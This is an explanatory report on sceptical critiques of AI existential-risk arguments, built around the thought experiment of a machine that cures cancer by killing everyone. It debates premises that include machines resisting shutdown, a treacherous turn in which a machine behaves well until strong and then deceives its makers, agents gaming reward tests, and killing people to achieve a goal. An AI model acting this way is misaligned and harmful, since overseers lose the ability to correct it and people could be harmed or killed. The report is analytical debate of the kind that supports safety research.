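# Sceptical critiques of existential-risk arguments from AI: the machine whose cure is worse than the disease

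## The scenario and the argument behind it

Some computer scientists and philosophers argue that a sufficiently powerful artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity without malice, by carrying out a badly worded order. They often explain the idea with a thought experiment in which a machine is told to cure cancer and does so by killing everyone. The story has no established name, so this report uses "the cure scenario" for it and for close variants in which a machine eliminates a problem by killing the people it was supposed to help.

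Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, tells the cancer version in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). The FAQ is an introduction for lay readers, loosely adapted from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Alexander uses the story to answer why a machine would turn on people whose commands are good if computers only do what people command.

Alexander starts by arguing that nobody can dictate every step towards a cure, because anyone who knew the steps could cure cancer without the machine. People therefore have to give the machine a final goal and let it choose the intermediate steps, such as experiments on protein folding. The machine then needs a way to choose between plans. In Alexander's example, work on protein folding would very probably cure 50% of cancers, while genetic engineering would have a moderate chance of curing 90%. To rank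 the two, the machine has to balance how much cancer each plan removes, how quickly, and with what chance of success, and in the story it considers nothing else.

On those measures the best plan is to hack into a nuclear base and launch all the missiles. Once everyone is dead there is no cancer left, whereas medicines work only some of the time. Launching missiles is also much faster than developing and distributing a drug, and Alexander takes it as certain that they would work. Because the plan scores highest on all three measures, the machine would choose it however the designers had weighted them. Only some further consideration, such as the survival of the patients, could change the ranking.

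### Russell's variants and some older ones

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has published several such stories. In 2019, he asked *New York Times* readers to imagine a superintelligent climate controller whose job is to return carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels. The controller concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero.

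In *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, Russell (2019) told a cancer story of his own. People ask a future machine for a cure as quickly as possible, since someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the machine has read the entire biomedical literature and picked out millions of untested compounds that might work. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours of different kinds, because medical trials on the whole population are the fastest route to a cure. In a companion story, people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. It develops a catalyst that restores the water's acidity to normal, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and people slowly suffocate.

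These stories differ in the role the harm plays. In Alexander's version and the climate controller's, the machine solves the problem by killing people. In Russell's cancer story, it uses people as experimental subjects. It may well find the cure, but Russell does not say how many people survive. In the ocean story, people suffocate as a side effect that the machine had no reason to avoid. A safeguard against one of these harms might not prevent the others. For instance, a rule against solving a problem by killing the people who have it would not obviously stop the machine from using the catalyst.

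The theme is much older than either author. Russell traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who by 1960 believed that people cannot define their true purposes correctly and completely. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his family. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole Earth into computing resources to prove a mathematical conjecture. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that such a machine might correctly predict that people would disapprove. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) takes from Bostrom's book the example of a machine told to maximise happiness, which might find it more efficient to destroy all life and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts. The best-known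 example is probably the paperclip maximiser, a machine that sacrifices everything to make paperclips.

Unlike the paperclip version, the cancer version gives the machine a noble goal, and Russell chose it for that reason. He had just described social media algorithms that maximise advertising revenue, and he expected some readers to reply that revenue was an ignoble goal, an objection they would not make to curing cancer.

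### Superintelligence, existential risk and misspecified objectives

The machine in all these stories is a superintelligence. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes Bostrom's definition of this as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that no human can beat is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

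An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alexander's story ends in extinction, the clearest case. A world where some people survived under the lasting control of a machine could also qualify.

A misspecified objective is a goal that leaves out or misstates part of what its designers want. Russell's example in *Human Compatible* is a self-driving car whose passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible. If the car takes this literally, it drives at 180 miles per hour and the passenger goes to prison. If the passenger adds that the car must obey the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic to keep its speed up. After enough added conditions, the car drives roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry.

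The results are so extreme because a machine that maximises an objective gives no weight to anything outside it, and so will give up any amount of an unmentioned good for the slightest gain in a mentioned one. If comfort has a weight of zero, one second saved on the road justifies any amount of nausea. The same is true if the unmentioned good is human life, however many lives are at stake. The machine fails because its goal is wrong, not because it lacks skill. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, quotes Russell on a robot that "has some objective and pursues it brilliantly to the destruction of mankind".

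Russell blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers write an objective into a machine and leave the machine to achieve it. He thinks this method did little damage for decades only because the machines were weak and mostly stayed in the laboratory.

### What the story can establish

A thought experiment like this one can refute the claim that a machine given a benevolent order must produce a benevolent result, because one coherent counterexample is enough. It can also illustrate how an omission from a goal leads to an extreme outcome. Using it as a prediction also requires evidence about how engineers actually build machines, what goals those machines end up with, and what they can do.

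Alexander and Russell use their stories somewhat differently. Alexander says that the cancer machine would go wrong "in almost comical ways", but he draws from it the fairly strong forecast that simple goals are likely to go very wrong unless common sense and a broader grasp of human values temper them. Russell calls his own world-ending stories "unsubtle". He expects people to actually give such machines goals like profit, user engagement or lower energy use, and he thinks a machine would find it easier to gradually manipulate what people want than to use force. In his Slate Star Codex review of *Human Compatible*, Alexander says that Russell, unlike Bostrom, does not rely on very sudden jumps in machine intelligence or swarms of tiny robots, and defends the much weaker claim that machines will at some point become smarter than people and that this may be worth worrying about.

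The difference affects which objections count. "No company would ever release a machine like that" is a serious objection to a forecast, but it doesn't show that the scenario is impossible. Showing that the story contradicts itself would defeat every use of it.

### Six premises and a conclusion

The argument behind the cancer story has several steps, which are easier to judge separately.

1. **A powerful machine gets a goal that omits things people care about.** In the story the goal covers the amount of cancer, the speed of the result and the chance of success, and it leaves out whether the patients live.
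2. **The machine pursues that goal even if it knows what people meant.** Alexander grants that the machine can work out that nobody wants this cure, but the order was to cure cancer as effectively as possible and made no reference to what people would like.
3. **The machine resists correction.** This step has no scene of its own in the story, because the missiles fly before anyone has tried to switch the machine off.
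4. **The machine becomes far more capable than people.** Alexander calls it a superintelligence from the first line, so the story begins after this has happened.
5. **That capability is enough to kill everyone.** The machine breaks into a nuclear base, launches all the missiles, and nobody survives.
6. **Nobody stops it in time.** No engineer, soldier or rival machine notices the plan or interrupts it between the order and the launch.
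7. **Conclusion: the machine kills everyone in the course of carrying out its order.**

Alexander states the first premise and spends most of the story on it. He states the fifth in a single clause. The second comes in his answer to the next question in the FAQ, where a reader asks whether a superintelligence would be too clever to make such a silly mistake.

He assumes the fourth and the sixth in the story but argues for them elsewhere. For the fourth, he gives several reasons why machines might pass quickly from human-level to superhuman ability, including that an AI able to do AI research could keep improving itself. For the sixth, he argues that isolation would not work. A superintelligence sealed in a cave is useless unless people take something out, and if they take out a cancer drug, they will inject millions of patients with a chemical the machine designed.

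He supports the third premise with a different machine, whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. If people switch it off, it will calculate none, so it has a reason to stop them from doing so. Russell makes the same argument about a machine that fetches coffee, and says it also holds for curing cancer.

The second and third premises rest on two theses from Bostrom's work that recur throughout the debate. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine does not become kinder merely by becoming cleverer. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A third idea, the treacherous turn, supports the sixth premise. A machine might behave well while it is weak and turn against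 people once it is strong enough to succeed. Alexander applies this to the cancer case, imagining a machine of merely human ability that is told to cure cancer and goes into medical research. Its makers may have given it the right goal, it may be sincere for now but change its methods when better ones come within reach, or it may already be deceiving them. Its good conduct at that stage would look the same in all three cases.

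The argument reaches its conclusion only if all its premises hold, so any estimate of the conclusion's probability has to consider them together. Sceptics noticed this early. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of the objections, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) trace to a 2014 article by the roboticist Alan Winfield the argument that AI becomes an existential risk only if a series of conditions holds. They reply that AI is already harmful and that the danger grows as machines become more sophisticated. That may be true, but it concerns harm in general rather than extinction. A sceptic who refutes one premise has answered this argument but has not shown that AI is safe, since people could still misuse a machine that did exactly as they asked.

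### Four kinds of sceptic

A sceptic here is anyone who rejects or doubts one or more of these steps. Many sceptics worry a good deal about other harms of AI. Critics have already sorted the sceptics' objections. Russell divides them into denial, deflection and over-simple solutions, while Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify them by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". It is fairer to sort the objections by what they dispute, because both schemes start from the assumption that the sceptics are wrong.

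Most of the short quotations that circulate in this debate also come from opponents. Russell collected several of them in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) to rebut them. They date from the 2010s and are more useful as statements of positions than as arguments for them.

One group holds that the scenario is incoherent. The roboticist Rodney Brooks denies that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals that humans had set, yet fail to understand the problems it was causing those humans. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has made the same objection to Russell. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues instead that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans", on which the scenario depends, is meaningless.

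Others understand the story but think one of its premises is false. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the machine-learning methods behind modern AI who was then at Facebook, rejects the third. He says machines will have no instinct for self-preservation "unless we build these emotions into them". The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees, and says that stories of machines deposing their masters project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He also rejects the sixth premise, because he expects the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with serious risks from AI before they cause damage. A report from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence cast doubt on the fourth, saying that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and were probably not even possible.

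A more agnostic position is that nobody can estimate the risk. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy attribute to Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, the view that the future is too uncertain for anyone to consider such concerns meaningfully. They place Michael Littman's view close to Ng's. Littman, a computer scientist, said in a 2015 interview that it was futile to study the safety of human-level AI seriously before anyone understood what such AI would be. He compared it to engineering airbags before anybody had thought of cars. Littman was objecting to designing safeguards, not to assigning probabilities, but he had the same reason, which was that the context was "still absurdly speculative". People who hold this position need not believe that any premise is false, only that nobody can tell whether the premises are true.

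Finally, some sceptics regard the scenario as the wrong priority. Ng also belongs in this group, since he compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and preferred to work on immediate, better-defined problems. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, complained that predictions of doom often ignore what AI could do to prevent medical errors and car accidents. A sceptic of this kind could accept all six premises as possibly true and still want the money and attention to go elsewhere. To change that person's mind, one would have to defend the premises and also show that work on this danger achieves more than the same effort spent on other dangers.

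## Whether anyone would give a machine such a goal

The first premise of the argument is that a powerful machine gets a goal that omits things people care about. People constantly leave things out of instructions, usually without harm, so the argument needs more than an ordinary omission. The goal also has to reward extreme measures, and the machine has to pursue it single-mindedly. Sceptics doubt that anyone would build such a machine, and some doubt that advanced AI will pursue goals in this way.

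### Open-ended and closed-ended goals

In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander distinguishes two sorts of goal. A closed-ended goal has a clear endpoint, such as finding the first hundred digits of pi. An open-ended goal is to do something as much as possible, such as finding as many digits of pi as possible within a year.

Alexander thinks open-ended goals are the dangerous kind. Suppose a machine can calculate a trillion digits in the year on its own hardware. It could instead spend a month trying to take over a supercomputer two hundred times faster. The attempt is worth making despite the lost time and some chance of failure. Taking over every computer in the world would be better still. A machine that only has to find a hundred digits has no such reason to look for more computers.

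In Alexander's story, the machine is ordered to cure cancer as effectively as possible, which makes the goal open-ended because a faster or surer method is always an improvement. Simply curing cancer would seem closed-ended, since nothing is left to do once there are no cases. Any closed-ended goal can become open-ended in this way if the machine has to maximise its chance of success. A machine asked for a hundred digits of pi could go on checking them forever, because each check makes an error slightly less likely. Designers could prevent this by telling the machine to stop once it is, say, 99% sure.

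A goal's endpoint limits how much a machine has reason to do, but not the means it can use. Russell's climate controller has a closed-ended goal, a particular level of carbon dioxide, and still reaches it by removing people.

The paperclip maximiser is the pure case of an open-ended goal. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In the magazine Skeptic's summary, the machine runs out of raw materials and then uses any atoms nearby, including those in people. Its goal has no stopping point and gives no weight to anything else. In a debate with Pinker published by the Future of Life Institute, Russell said that Bostrom does not consider this one of the likelier ways for humanity to end, and described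 it as a thought experiment about how badly people judge the consequences of goals that seem innocuous.

Such a machine sacrifices whatever its score omits, just as Russell's car sacrifices any amount of comfort to save a second. This includes things it has no reason to attack, because they use the same resources. If one more unit of energy speeds up cancer research at all, the machine will take it from homes and farms. Russell says that an optimiser will typically push whatever its designers left out to extreme values, because doing so improves the result on what they included.

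### A worked example

A calculation with assumed figures shows how much depends on the omission. Of 8 billion people, 50 million have cancer. A machine scores each plan by the expected number of cases it would remove. Developing a medicine has a 50% chance of removing every case and otherwise removes none, so it scores 25 million. Killing everyone is certain to remove every case, so it scores 50 million and the machine chooses it.

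Now suppose the designers add human life to the score. For each death the machine causes, they subtract *w* cancer cases. Medicine still scores 25 million, while killing everyone scores 50 million minus 8 billion times *w*. Medicine therefore wins if

*w* > 25 million / 8 billion, or about 0.003.

That is roughly one 320th of a cancer case per death. Designers could grossly undervalue a life, at a hundredth of a cancer case, and the machine would still choose medicine. This result hardly depends on the assumed 50% chance that medicine works. Even if that chance were almost zero, a weight of just over 0.006 cases per death would be enough to rule out killing everyone.

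This part of the calculation supports the sceptic. Alexander's version of the story works only if the designers give human life almost no weight, which is much harder to believe than that they give it slightly too little.

The threshold depends on which plans the machine considers. Killing only the 50 million patients would score 50 million minus 50 million times *w*, which beats medicine as long as *w* is below 0.5. Designers who had checked their weight only against a plan to kill everyone could miss this. Still, anyone who thought a death at least as bad as a case of cancer would choose a weight that rules out both plans.

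Then the machine finds a plan that keeps everyone alive but permanently unconscious, with all disease halted. This removes 50 million cases and causes no deaths, so it beats medicine whatever the value of *w*.

| Plan | Expected cases removed (millions) | Deaths caused (millions) | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 0.01 | Score if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a medicine | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
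| Kill everyone | 50 | 8,000 | 50 | −30 | −7,950 |
| Kill only the patients | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49.5 | 0 |
| Keep everyone unconscious | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In this case the worrier has the stronger argument. Raising the weight on life doesn't help, because the score has no term for consciousness. The designers can add one, but they would also have to anticipate the next bad plan.

Alexander describes the same problem with rules in place of weights. If people tell the machine to cure cancer without killing anybody, it might reprogram itself to remove the rule. If they forbid that, it might build a copy of itself that lacks the rule. It might also release a deadly virus and attribute the deaths to the virus rather than to itself. A stricter rule against causing any death could block the real cure, since one of a million people it saves will probably commit a murder.

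Each repair does remove a class of harmful plans, though, and the calculation does not show that what remains is always as bad as extinction. Russell says that designers who put a thousand terms in an objective have probably left out another million. As an example of something no list would include, he gives the colour of the sky. Many people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes, but the change would not kill them. His stronger point is that a superintelligence would think of actions no human had conceived of, so designers could not know in advance which of their omissions were dangerous.

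### Pinker's "artificially stupid" machine

Pinker thinks nobody would give a machine such a goal. In *Steven Pinker* (2018), a Quillette interview, he considered a system that pursued one goal, such as making paperclips, and was oblivious to every other, such as not turning people into paperclips. He called it "artificially stupid" and said that no technologically sophisticated society would ever invent one and give it power. His objection combines a claim about what intelligence is with a claim about what engineers do.

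In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from one of his books, Pinker argues that intelligence consists of choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, so this ability is not something engineers add to it. In an exchange published in Aaronson (2022), *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, he defined intelligence more fully as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, where "a goal" is shorthand for several goals that trade off against each other. He also complained that the standard risk scenario gives a machine a "preposterously generic single goal".

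This doesn't quite work against the cancer machine, which already balances three considerations well but whose list is too short. In the same exchange, Pinker says that goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent and that someone has to build them into a system from outside. If so, a machine could be excellent at trading off its goals and still lack an important one. Pinker could reply that a really intelligent machine would fill the gap by working out what people meant, but that is an objection to the second premise.

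Pinker's claim about engineers is stronger. When people design a car, he told Russell, they don't just give it the goal of getting from A to B as fast as possible. They also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He finds it absurd that designers clever enough to build a superintelligence would put it in charge of the planet's infrastructure without testing it first. His *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* bases the argument on the safety record of advanced societies, where rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.

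Russell replied that the contrast between one goal and many is a red herring. A machine's goals, however many it has, amount to a ranking of possible futures, and the question is whether that ranking matches what people want. Pinker answered that the frightening stories all involve a single goal. He is right about the stories, and the number of goals matters in the worked example, where even a crude second goal prevents the most famous ending. But Russell's argument requires only a ranking that is wrong somewhere important, such as one that favours the plan to keep everyone unconscious.

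They also disagreed about testing. Russell pointed out that Intel tested its Pentium chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a bug. One might expect a test to reveal a plan to kill everyone more readily than a rare arithmetic error. The comparison is closer if the dangerous plan only becomes available after the test, when the machine has more power.

The accident record is good evidence that societies learn to make technology safer. Pinker says they did so by collecting accident statistics and responding with new rules and designs. This works when people survive the early accidents. It would work for AI too if smaller failures came first, and Russell himself thinks there would probably be some early warnings.

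By the end of the debate, Pinker and Russell were closer than their language suggested. Pinker agreed that an extremely powerful optimiser with a single goal would be a menace, and allowed that he might have overestimated the common sense of the AI community. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, writes that it is not rational to deploy machines with fixed objectives when there is a significant chance that those objectives differ from people's own. They disagree about whether engineers are already avoiding this mistake. Pinker thinks they are, and that no existing artefact works like the machines in the stories, while Russell thinks almost all current AI development follows the standard model of fixed objectives.

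Russell proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine would tend to leave alone anything whose value it did not know. When considering the plan to keep everyone unconscious, it would have to allow that people might care about being awake, even though nobody had listed that.

### Goals learned from examples

The cancer story depends on somebody writing the goal down. Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't get their behaviour from a written goal such as a formula that counts cancer cases. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in enormous quantities of human text, then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. If a user asks for help with curing cancer, the model draws on a great deal of medical writing by people who took for granted that the patients should live.

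Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, made a general version of this objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She was answering the claim that human value is "fragile". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, had argued that leaving a single component out of a description of human values could ruin the result. Without boredom, for example, the future that best fits the description might be one perfect moment repeated again and again.

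Grace replies that one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose looks nothing like a normal face. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but a machine that learns faces from photographs almost never does. In the same way, a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, while a machine that learned them from examples would be more likely to get everything slightly wrong. Grace thinks such small errors may well be tolerable, since people's values also differ.

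In the worked example, setting the weight on life to zero is like leaving out the nose. Grace's argument makes that mistake look unlikely for a machine trained on human writing. It is less reassuring about subtler mistakes, and she admits that nobody knows how close to human values is close enough. She also mentions a worse possibility, that training might produce a machine that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want. Its real values could then be almost anything.

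A second reply is that learning from people still relies on imperfect measures. When people rate a model's answers, the ratings record what they approved of at the time, and someone may approve of a confident answer that is false. Developers also train AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, by scoring the outcome of long assignments. An agent might be rewarded for writing a program that passes a set of automatic tests, in which case the score omits anything the tests don't check. Existing systems sometimes score well in ways their designers did not want, a failure known as specification gaming.

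So the formula has partly come back, but it plays a different role from the order in Alexander's story. Training makes behaviour that earned a high score more likely in future. It does not follow that the finished system tries to maximise the score, or that it has any single aim. A faulty reward might produce an agent with some bad habits, such as writing code that only passes the tests, but that agent is still very different from one that would sacrifice everything for a higher score. The first premise is therefore more plausible today as a claim about flawed training than about a badly worded order, though the flaw would still have to outweigh what the system had learned about the value of human life.

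### Whether advanced machines will pursue goals in this way

Grace also doubts that advanced AI will be goal-directed in the sense the argument needs. To show that most goals are dangerous, the argument has to assume that the AI maximises utility, always choosing whatever best promotes one fixed measure of how good the outcomes are. But a system can reliably tend to bring something about without maximising utility.

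Grace illustrates the range with a thermostat. An ordinary one switches the heating on and off. A cleverer one might also control the windows. At the far end is a machine that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A useful machine need not be at that end of the range. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep the house tidy without looking for new ways to do so, and it would have no tendency to turn itself into a maximiser.

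The usual reply is that the market will favour machines that pursue goals more fully, because they save people the work of deciding what to do. Grace agrees that there is some pressure of this kind but thinks there is also pressure against it. If maximisers tend to cause harm whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they will cause small harms to their users well before they can cause large ones, and customers will prefer something tamer. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

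Another argument is that a machine with inconsistent preferences would have reason to correct them, and that doing so would make it more like a maximiser. Grace responds with the example of a machine that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. She suspects most corrections would do better than this, but says nobody has shown how strong the pressure towards consistency is, or how much consistency a disaster would require.

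Her last doubt is about how long-term machines' goals would be. Someone who only wants to win their current timed chess game has no reason to spend it raising money to invest in better chess. If most machines have short-term goals, few of them will have a reason to take over the world. This is a good answer to stories in which a machine accumulates power for years, but it is less useful against the cancer machine, which picks the missiles partly because they are quick. A short deadline would make that plan more attractive, provided the machine could already carry it out.

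Part of this argument is out of date. In 2022, Grace sketched a future in which customers mostly wanted systems that turned an input into an output, like the text and image generators of the time. Companies have since put much more effort into agents, and training them on scored outcomes rewards any method that scores highly, including methods nobody foresaw. This pushes agents towards the far end of her range, though it does not show that today's agents are near it. She also imagined systems that make strategic plans to increase a company's profits but never consider taking control of everyone's brains, because their designers did not give them that kind of behaviour. An agent that works on a long task could be like this.

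Curing cancer is a harder case for Grace than tidying a house. It requires finding a new route to the goal, which a machine made of fixed reflexes will not do, so Alexander thought people would have to leave the steps to the machine. But the machine that looks for the cure need not be the one that decides what to do in the world. Grace points out that a system without goals could do nearly all of the same intellectual work if a person looked at the objective and chose what to ask it for. Pinker similarly suggests in Aaronson that people should build the best possible predictor of protein folding and not worry about whether it can do anything else. A program that searches only among molecules does not consider plans involving missiles.

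The sceptic's case then depends on whether developers will settle for such tools when a machine that runs the whole research project might be faster or cheaper. Grace expects them to hold back to the extent that the side effects harm users. Where the side effects harm other people, she thinks the market will probably produce machines that pursue goals more fully than is good for society.

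## Whether a machine could understand the order and still carry it out literally

The second premise is that the machine pursues its goal even if it knows what people meant. Several sceptics think this is a contradiction. They argue that a machine able to break into a nuclear base must understand people and institutions very well, so it must also know that anyone who asks for a cancer cure wants the patients to live. If it doesn't know this, they think it is too stupid to be dangerous.

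Three failures could lead the machine to launch the missiles. It might be wrong about the facts and believe, for example, that radiation destroys tumours without harming people. It might misunderstand the instruction and take "cure cancer" to mean that its makers want no more cases, whatever the consequences. Or it might make neither mistake but have a different goal from its makers. In that case it knows that the missiles will kill everyone and that this will horrify the people who gave the order, but it aims only to reduce the number of cases.

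Greater intelligence should make errors about facts and instructions rarer, because both are false beliefs. It is much less clear that greater intelligence would correct a difference in goals. Alexander's story is about a difference in goals, since he grants that the machine knows people will hate its cure. But people often tell such stories in words that suggest a misunderstanding. Russell wrote that his climate controller "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero". *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019) describes machines "catastrophically misinterpreting human desires" as a common theme of science fiction. Some of the sceptics' objections therefore work better against the wording of the stories than against the argument behind them.

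### Smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was one of the first to make the charge of contradiction. In 2001, he had proposed that superintelligent machines should recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and value it above all. In a 2003 mailing-list message, which Hibbard (2003) quotes in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky objected that a drug that made everyone euphoric would satisfy such a machine, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins with the right expressions. He said the design would appear to work until the machine had the power to replace people with mannequins.

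Yudkowsky later used a simpler example in a draft book chapter. Engineers train a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, and a superintelligence uses the network's output as its goal. If the network also classifies a microscopic picture of a smiley face as smiling, the machine might fill the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard (2006) answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that the example assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. He said that even simple networks can learn the difference. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human.

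The contradiction disappears if different parts of the machine do the planning and the scoring. To make molecular smileys, the planning part needs an accurate model of what they are. The scoring part, which learned from photographs, still gives them the highest score. Hibbard had just explained that reinforcement learning, the method he had in mind, separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. On that design, improving the planner does not make the scorer more accurate. Hibbard's objection rules out a machine that mistakes smileys for people, so it does not apply to this one, whose planner can tell them apart.

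He is more convincing when he says that engineers could build a better scorer. Yudkowsky returned to this in 2011, in a passage that Loosemore (2014) quotes in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a sceptical paper about such scenarios. Yudkowsky wrote that even a million training pictures might not rule out every tiny object the machine could design, and that if they did, the machine would fill the galaxy with smiling human faces instead. The point about human faces is stronger because it holds even if the machine recognises smiling faces perfectly. A person whose smile a surgeon has fixed in place may not be happy.

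Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard could always appeal to some other algorithm that avoided the problem in an unspecified way. Hibbard replied in a June 2006 message, *Re: Two draft papers*, that Yudkowsky was relying on specific examples, such as primitive neural networks, and had not demonstrated a general problem. Both complaints are fair, since nobody can inspect an algorithm that doesn't exist yet, and the failure of one algorithm doesn't prove that all of them would fail.

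### Knowing without caring

In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander answers the charge of contradiction with an analogy to contraception. People evolved an urge to have sex because sex led to reproduction. They now understand this but use condoms anyway, because knowing why the urge evolved doesn't change what they want.

This is a real case, so it is better evidence than another story about machines. It shows that a mind can understand the process that shaped it without adopting the "aim" of that process. But developers can explain their aims to a machine and correct it when it ignores them, and evolution did neither with people. The analogy refutes the claim that understanding guarantees obedience, but it is weak evidence of how often careful training would fail to produce obedience.

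Yudkowsky blames the sceptics' expectation on a mistaken picture of programming. In his 2008 essay *Ghosts in the Machine*, he says people imagine a little ghost inside the computer that reads the program and decides whether to follow it. He repeats a tutor's story about a student whose program was supposed to add up the cost of some apples and carrots. It printed the totals before calculating them, so it always printed zeroes. The student thought the computer should put the lines in the obvious order. Yudkowsky replies that "there is no ghost who looks over the instructions", so a machine will read its orders charitably only if something in its construction makes it do so.

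One commenter pointed out that the student would have been right in some programming languages, where the computer does work out the order for itself. This fits Yudkowsky's argument, since people had to design those languages to work that way. It is also mildly encouraging, because it shows that designers can sometimes build in the helpfulness the student took for granted.

In 2013, the writer Rob Bensinger condensed the reply into the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care", which people still use. A superintelligence might understand a wish better than the person who made it. Its picture of the world would then include what people value, but its goal might still have nothing to do with those values.

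A calculation makes the difference clearer. Take the machine that scores medicine at 25 million cancer cases removed and killing all 8 billion people at 50 million. Suppose it is 99% sure that its makers wanted everyone to live. If its goal is simply to remove cases, that 99% appears nowhere in the score, so it still kills everyone. Now suppose its goal is to do what its makers meant. It thinks there is a probability *p* that they wanted everyone to live, in which case each death cancels out one case removed. Otherwise, they cared only about the number of cases. Killing everyone then has an expected score, in millions, of

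(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (50 − 8,000) = 50 − 8,000*p*.

Medicine still scores 25, so it has the higher score whenever *p* is above 25/8,000, or about 0.3%. A faint suspicion that its makers would mind is therefore enough to stop this machine, even if it doesn't understand them very well. Understanding them perfectly would not change what the other machine does.

### Loosemore's fallible machine

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher then at Wells College, looked for the contradiction in the machine's view of its own reasoning. His main example is a machine told to maximise human happiness that decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Because his argument concerns only the machine's consistency, he doesn't have to assume that it shares human values.

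Loosemore argues that a superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its more abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, new information can overturn its beliefs, and its probabilities contain errors. It cannot search forever, so its conclusions sometimes depend on where it happened to stop. Its engineers may also change its reasoning methods, with unexpected effects. Suppose the programmers tell it that the drip plan is the result of such an error. If it goes ahead anyway, it is treating its conclusion as beyond question while knowing that its conclusions are sometimes wrong. Loosemore calls this the "doctrine of logical infallibility" and doubts that any coherent, intelligent system could tolerate the contradiction.

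In a longer version of the paper, Loosemore adds an argument about the machine's past. A machine that ignores overwhelming evidence against the drip has probably ignored inconvenient evidence before. It would have spent its whole "childhood" making such blunders, so it is hard to see how it became superintelligent.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to Loosemore, denies that Yudkowsky believes in any such doctrine. On Yudkowsky's view, the machine learns from the protests that its programmers regard its goal as a mistake. It carries on because nobody programmed it to want what they want.

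This reply works because Loosemore uses "error" for two different things. If the machine has misjudged how happy the drip will make people, the protests are evidence that it has failed by its own standard, and a fallible machine should reconsider. If the programmers gave it the wrong goal, the mistake was theirs, and the machine can accept that it has every weakness on Loosemore's list and still have no reason to stop. In the cancer case, a machine that counts only cases should hesitate if it doubts that the missiles would work, but not if it doubts that anybody wanted them launched. Loosemore's objection is therefore a good one against a machine that is wrong about the facts or has misread its instructions, but not against one whose goal differs from what its programmers intended.

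His point about unclear concepts goes further. A machine has to work out what happiness is rather than simply count it, and what people say about the drip is evidence. If the machine's goal depends on a concept it keeps learning about, their protests help show whether the plan achieves that goal. The same applies to "cure", since nobody would call a dead patient cured. The disaster therefore happens only if the designers tied the goal to some fixed measure, such as the number of cases.

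The argument from the machine's past is weaker. A machine becomes capable by correcting its mistakes about the world, and experiments can reveal those mistakes, such as a wrong prediction about a protein. Bensinger pointed out that it is much harder to set up a similar process for ethical dilemmas. A machine could therefore be an excellent learner and still have a faulty goal. Loosemore's argument is somewhat stronger if the faulty goal causes small, visible harms early on, because developers can then correct those too.

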